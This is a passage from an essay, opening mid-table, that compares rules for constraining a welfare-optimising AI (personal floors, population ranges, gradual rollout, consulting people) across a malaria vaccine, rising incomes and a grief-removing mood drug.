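| Step by step | Fast, since many countries already live without malaria | Fairly fast at first, with a watch on prices, wages and pollution | Volunteers only, for decades |

The vaccine and the rise in incomes do well under every rule except a strict floor, which suggests that the strict floor is flawed. The rules differ more sharply on the mood drug. Floors and sorting both depend on a list of valued things, and either would allow the drug if the list left out grief. Most people drawing up such a list would probably forget grief because hardly anyone wants to grieve, even though they might be disturbed by a parent who felt little at a child's funeral.

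Asking people would reveal the omission if the AI described the drug honestly, but only while enough of them were not taking it. Once most people were taking it, the AI would be asking people whose minds the drug had altered, and they might well say they missed nothing. The step-by-step rule handles this best because it keeps a large group off the drug for comparison and gives friends and relatives time to notice what the users cannot.

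If ranges are there to keep the AI close to good evidence, these rules probably work best in combination. Personal floors, with some tolerance for small losses, would protect what people value in their own lives, and the present maximum would still cap each variable. If a population statistic left its range, the AI would question the change and proceed more slowly, but the change would not be vetoed. The vaccine could then go ahead almost at once, because evidence from countries without malaria already answers the question. The AI would have to wait for trial results on the mood drug. Whatever the results, people who preferred to keep their grief could refuse the drug, because the floors also protect people's control over their own affairs.
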